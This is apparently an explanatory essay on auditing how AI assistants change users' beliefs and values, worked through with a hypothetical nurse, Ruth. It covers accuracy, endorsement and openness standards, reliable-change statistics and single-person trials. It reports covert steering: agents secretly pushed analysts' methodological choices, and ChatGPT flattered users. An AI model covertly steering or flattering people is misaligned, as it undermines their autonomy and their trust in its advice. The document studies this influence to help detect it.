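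The main objection is that true statements can mislead. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes research in which biases in chatbots' answers to neutral questions influenced opinions even when the facts were correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adds that if regulators focus on accuracy, companies may make their models sound more reliable instead of making them more reliable, and users may question the models less.

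Accuracy also cannot settle questions of value. If Ruth's rating of her career rises from 50 to 62, neither number is true or false, although the assistant may have raised her rating by making false claims about the senior post.

### The person's own endorsement

Another standard is whether the person would approve of the change. Auditors could ask people which kinds of influence they would accept before they start using the assistant, so that it has not yet affected their judgment. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others worried about bias. The other 82% did not necessarily approve, since they may not have mentioned the subject.

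People cannot judge in advance arguments they have not heard. In January, Ruth might have rejected any attempt to interest her in management, but by July she might be glad of it. Sharma and colleagues face a related problem in their analysis of Claude conversations, because they define value judgment distortion as a change that doesn't reflect the user's "authentic values". If Ruth has always felt torn between ambition and family, an auditor cannot easily say which of the two is authentic.

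If she is asked in July instead, she can use everything she has learned. But the influence may have caused her approval, as with Alice and Bob in Carroll and colleagues' examples, and she may not know how much she was influenced.

An experiment by Anthropic illustrates the second problem. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option their AI agent favoured, and nobody told the analysts. They switched from their initial view 60% of the time when the agent opposed it and 6% of the time when the agent agreed with it.

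Afterwards, 52% of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's. Yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had those who acknowledged its leading role. The sample was small, at 50 people, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. But the result gives auditors good reason not to accept "I decided for myself" as evidence that an assistant had no effect.

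### Openness

Auditors could also ask whether the assistant influenced people openly. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This standard doesn't depend on whether the new opinion is correct. Auditors with access to an assistant's instructions can check them for hidden aims, but they can't rely on users to report such aims, since most participants in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues didn't notice the steering.

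The two disclosure experiments mentioned earlier had different results on whether openness weakens influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a card revealing the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced its influence by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 policy issues, while a simpler label had little effect. In *Just the Facts*, presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference.

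The two experiments differed in topic and in how much they disclosed, so the reason their results differed is uncertain. Auditors could still use disclosure as a test by telling a random half of users what the assistant had been trying to do, then asking everyone for their views again. If the shift disappears among the users who were told, it probably depended on concealment, although some people may also reject good arguments because they resent the attempt to persuade them.

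The main objection to this standard is that an assistant can influence people without anyone intending it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate influence that arises from an interaction with no identifiable human intention behind it. ChatGPT flattered people in April 2025 without OpenAI intending it to, so OpenAI had no hidden aim to disclose. A company can disclose such an effect only after someone has measured it.

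Whether influence is open is also unrelated to the size of its effect. In Kalla's experiment, the open conversation moved people far more than the hidden arguments did, but only the hidden arguments violate this standard. A regulator might therefore ban hidden persuasion whatever its measured effect, and use a smallest effect of interest only for influence that is open or unintended.

Auditors can choose among these standards based on what they are measuring. They can use accuracy for a belief about whether a hospital will close and deliberation for an opinion about taxes. For Ruth's career rating, they could combine openness with her own endorsement. In July, they could show her that the assistant had discussed the senior post in 40 conversations and encouraged her to take it in 38 of them, then ask whether she stands by her new answer. Her reply would still reflect any change in her standards,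 but she would give it knowing how often the assistant had encouraged her.

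## Auditing one person

A trial can measure how far an assistant moves people on average, but Ruth may want to know how far it has moved her. Her rating of career importance rose from 50 to 62, and no comparison group shares her job, marriage and history. She can calculate whether the 12-point rise is more than noise. To find the cause, she would have to experiment on herself, which works better for habits and moods than for beliefs.

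### How far one person has to move

Psychotherapists face the same problem when a client's score improves. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide the change by the typical difference between two scores from someone who hasn't changed. The result is the reliable change index:

index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

The formula includes the 2 because both scores contain noise. In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.8. Dividing the 15-point change by the standard error of the difference, 4.74, gives an index of 3.16. Among people who hadn't changed, noise alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so the client has probably changed.

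Suppose Ruth answers several questions about her career instead of one, which raises the reliability from the 0.7 used earlier to 0.8. With an SD of 20, the calculation is:

20 × √(2 × 0.2) = 12.65 points

1.96 × 12.65 = 24.8 points

Her score moved 12 points, which gives an index of 0.95. About a third of people who hadn't changed would see their scores shift at least that much. Her score would have to move about 25 points before noise became an unlikely explanation.

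This doesn't show that Ruth stayed the same. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such a result "indeterminate". If her career really had become 12 points more important to her, the index would pass 1.96 only about 16% of the time. The real change would have to be about 35 points for the index to have an 80% chance of passing 1.96. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, criticises the index for this insensitivity and considers it the best available method in only a few situations.

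Ruth can lower the threshold by taking more readings. The average of four independent readings has half the noise of a single reading, so four in January and four in July would bring the threshold down to about 12.4 points. The improvement is smaller if the readings share some of their noise, as they would if a bad month at work lowered all four January ratings or if she remembered on Thursday what she answered on Monday. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the threshold would fall only to about 20 points.

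She also needs an SD and a reliability from the same group of people. Suppose nurses' ratings have an SD of 14, because nurses resemble one another more than the general public does, but each rating is as noisy as one from the public. If Ruth combined that SD with the public's reliability of 0.8, she would get a threshold of 17 points. But the reliability among nurses would be about 0.59, which brings the threshold back to 25 points.

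If she tracks 20 beliefs this way, she should expect about one to cross the threshold by chance. Even a very large index rules out only noise, not other causes such as her sister's move abroad.

### Alternating periods in random order

To test whether the assistant is causing a change, Ruth could compare several periods when she uses it with several when she doesn't. Doctors call this a single-person or n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between a treatment and a comparison in random order.

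Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, ran 200 such trials. Each participant had stopped taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) because of muscle symptoms, or was thinking of stopping for that reason. Each was to take a statin for three two-month periods and an identical dummy pill for three, without knowing which was which. They rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 every day in the last week of each period. The ratings averaged 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the dummy pill.

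Participants also received their own results. Of the 113 who discussed theirs at the end, 17 had symptoms at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told the other 96 that statins were unlikely to be the cause of their symptoms. Of the 113, 74 had gone back to statins or intended to. But the trial lasted a year, and 86 of the 200 participants didn't finish it.

The order has to be random because people tend to stop things when they feel worst. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, describe patients who stop taking statins when their pain peaks, after which it can only improve, and restart when they feel well, after which it can only get worse. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she stopped using the assistant after a miserable week, felt better the next, and concluded that stopping had helped.

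The random order also provides the statistical test. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, reanalyse the case of a 23-year-old woman who took a hormone supplement during three menstrual cycles and a placebo during three, with neither more than twice in a row, which allows 14 possible orders. Researchers had expected the supplement to improve her mood, but her mood averaged 3.89 out of 5 with the supplement and 3.97 with the placebo. Tanious and Onghena kept her six scores in place and recalculated the difference between supplement and placebo for each possible order. In 11 of the 14, the difference favoured the supplement at least as much as in the order she actually followed, so p = 11 ÷ 14 = 0.79.

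With 14 orders, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 14, or 0.07, so no result from those six periods could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Eight periods under the same rule allow 34 orders and a smallest p-value of 0.03. Ruth would need at least eight periods, which would take 16 weeks if each lasted two weeks.

Unlike the statin patients, Ruth will know which period she is in. In a related trial, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021, *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*) gave patients four months of statins, four of dummy pills and four of empty bottles. Symptoms rose in much the same way when patients started either pill, so expectation may have caused much of the rise. If Ruth believes that late-night chats ruin her sleep, she may sleep badly in the weeks when she uses the assistant. Changes to a single feature would be easier to hide from her. A friend could switch the assistant's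 standing instructions between "be encouraging" and "be neutral" in a random order and keep the order in an envelope, though Ruth might guess from the replies.

### Why beliefs do not suit on-and-off periods

Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, require that the effect in a single-person trial appear within one period and not carry over for long into later ones. Herrett and colleagues waited seven weeks in each period for the previous pill to wear off before collecting ratings.

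Sleep, mood and time spent with friends can meet both conditions. Ruth may need periods longer than two weeks, though, because in the trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop, the group banned for two weeks was still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended than the group banned for one day.

A belief may not revert at all. Suppose the assistant cuts the time Ruth spends on the phone to friends by 10 minutes a day whenever she uses it. Suppose it also convinces her in her first period of use that her hospital will probably close, which raises her rating of that belief by 30 points for good:

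| Period | Phone calls, minutes a day | Belief that the hospital will close |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Without | 40 | 40 |
| 2. With | 30 | 70 |
| 3. Without | 40 | 70 |
| 4. With | 30 | 70 |
| 5. Without | 40 | 70 |
| 6. With | 30 | 70 |
| Average with minus average without | −10 | +10 |

The trial correctly estimates the effect on phone calls but detects only a third of the effect on the belief. If the random order had started with a period of use, all six belief ratings would have been 70 and the estimated effect would have been zero. Longer breaks wouldn't help, because the change in belief isn't wearing off.

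*Practice-Based Research in Complementary Medicine* recommends a multiple-baseline design for skills that people cannot unlearn. This design starts the treatment at different times for different outcomes and never withdraws it. Tanious and Onghena give the example of a patient who fears crowds, narrow spaces and windowless rooms. The therapist treats the fear of crowds first, while the patient keeps rating all three fears. If each fear subsides only after its own treatment begins, the therapy is the likely cause.

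Ruth could do the same with three questions she has never raised with the assistant, such as whether her hospital will close, whether house prices in the city will fall and whether magnesium helps people sleep. She would rate all three every week and draw a different starting week for each from ten possible weeks. That gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible schedules, enough for a useful test. Until its starting week, each question serves as an off-topic item for the others.

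This would show how planned conversations affect her views on new topics. It can't measure how months of earlier conversations have already affected her view of her career, and the weekly ratings may themselves change her beliefs.

### A sealed statement and off-topic items

Ruth has to rely on records for any value she has already discussed at length. The most useful record is one she wrote before she began discussing it. Memory is a poor substitute. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* cites research in which the growth people perceived in themselves was only weakly related to the growth measured by before-and-after tests.

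The statement should be dated and include her ratings, preferably averaged over several days, and what the numbers mean to her. A note such as "80 means I would move house for a promotion" will help her notice in July if her idea of 80 has changed. The statement should also record decisions she expects to make and whom she would turn to with a personal problem. Participants in the 28-day trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* were asked that last question at the start.

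She then seals the statement and gives it to someone else, so that she can't revise it or look up her old answers and repeat them. In July, she answers everything again before opening the envelope. The comparison can show that her answers changed and roughly when, but not why. If she has already used an assistant for a year, a statement written today can only help detect later changes.

Off-topic items narrow down the possible causes a little. Suppose Ruth's statement covers ten beliefs that she later discusses with the assistant and ten that she never mentions to it. She scores each change as positive if it went the way the assistant argued, and gives each undiscussed belief a direction by tossing a coin in January. If each rating is as noisy as her career score, and the errors are independent, the gap between the two averages has to exceed about 11 points before noise becomes an unlikely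 explanation:

1.96 × 12.65 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 11.1

A general change, such as a new habit of giving extreme answers, would not explain a gap of that size well, but events that affected only the subjects she discussed, such as the job cuts at her hospital, could still explain it.

### Ratings by someone who knows her

Ruth could also ask a friend or colleague, whom psychologists would call an informant, to rate her in January and July. Jacobson and Truax mention that one proposed test of whether a therapy has made a meaningful difference is whether peers and partners can recognise the change. An informant's ratings would be especially useful if the assistant had changed how Ruth uses the scale, because the informant would still be using it as before.

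Informants and the people they rate often notice different changes. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* found that nearly all the effects of life events appeared only in people's own ratings or only in their informants'. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that few studies have followed both kinds of rating over time, with inconsistent results, though one study of 1,630 older adults found strong agreement.

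If Ruth's friend has noticed nothing, Ruth may still have changed her mind in private. If Ruth and her friend both report a change, it has probably affected Ruth's behaviour, whatever the cause. The friend should answer questions about things she can see, such as how often Ruth turns down extra shifts to be at home, and shouldn't know that the assistant is under suspicion. Ruth's husband would be a poor choice because he has a stake in whether she takes the post in the city.

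### Comparison with a reference panel

Ruth can see how unusual her change is by comparing it with a reference panel, a large group of people who answered the same questions over the same months. Changes in the panel's scores reflect real changes in people over six months as well as noise, while the reliable change index accounts only for noise. If the panel's average rose by 4 points during a round of hospital job cuts, only 8 of Ruth's 12 points need a more personal explanation.

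*When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* followed students through four years of college and found that conscientiousness rose on average while agreeableness did not. A student who became more conscientious while using an AI assistant might therefore credit the assistant for a change that was happening to her classmates too.

If researchers had randomly assigned the panel's members to use an assistant or go without, Ruth could also get a rough probability that hers was responsible. In the invented example from the previous section, 26 in 1,000 people without an assistant rose by at least 30 points, compared with 50 in 1,000 users. For a user who had risen that far, the probability that she would not have done so without the assistant is:

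(50 − 26) ÷ 50 = 48%

This assumes that Ruth is typical of the panel's users and that the assistant didn't prevent such a rise in anyone. For a value that doesn't revert when use stops, this is about as close to an answer as one person can get, and it gives her roughly even odds.

### Where to keep the record

These records would hold Ruth's doubts about her marriage, her plans to leave her employer and her friend's opinion of her. Researchers who collect such material take precautions that she would have to arrange herself. In the 28-day trial, Fang and colleagues had OpenAI staff remove identifying details from the conversations before the MIT team received them, so the company under study handled the data first. Guingrich and Graziano told participants not to disclose sensitive details to Replika. Ruth can't follow that instruction if she wants to find out how confiding in the assistant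 affects her.

Storing the January statement in the assistant, so that it could remind her in July, would undermine both the audit and her privacy. The assistant could quote her old answers back to her, which might make her stick to them, or tailor its arguments to the doubts she had listed. If she asked it in July how she had changed, its summary could also influence her answer.

Ruth can keep her records from the assistant by storing them on paper in a friend's drawer or in a file on a device it can't read. She can limit what a leak would reveal by keeping only ratings, dates and topics instead of whole conversations, and by setting a date to destroy them. If she wants the conversations too, she could export them and leave them unread until July. Guingrich and Graziano asked for participants' chats only at the end of their trial, so that participants would use the chatbot naturally. If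 the researchers running the panel publish the spread of changes, Ruth can see where her own change falls without sending anyone her answers.
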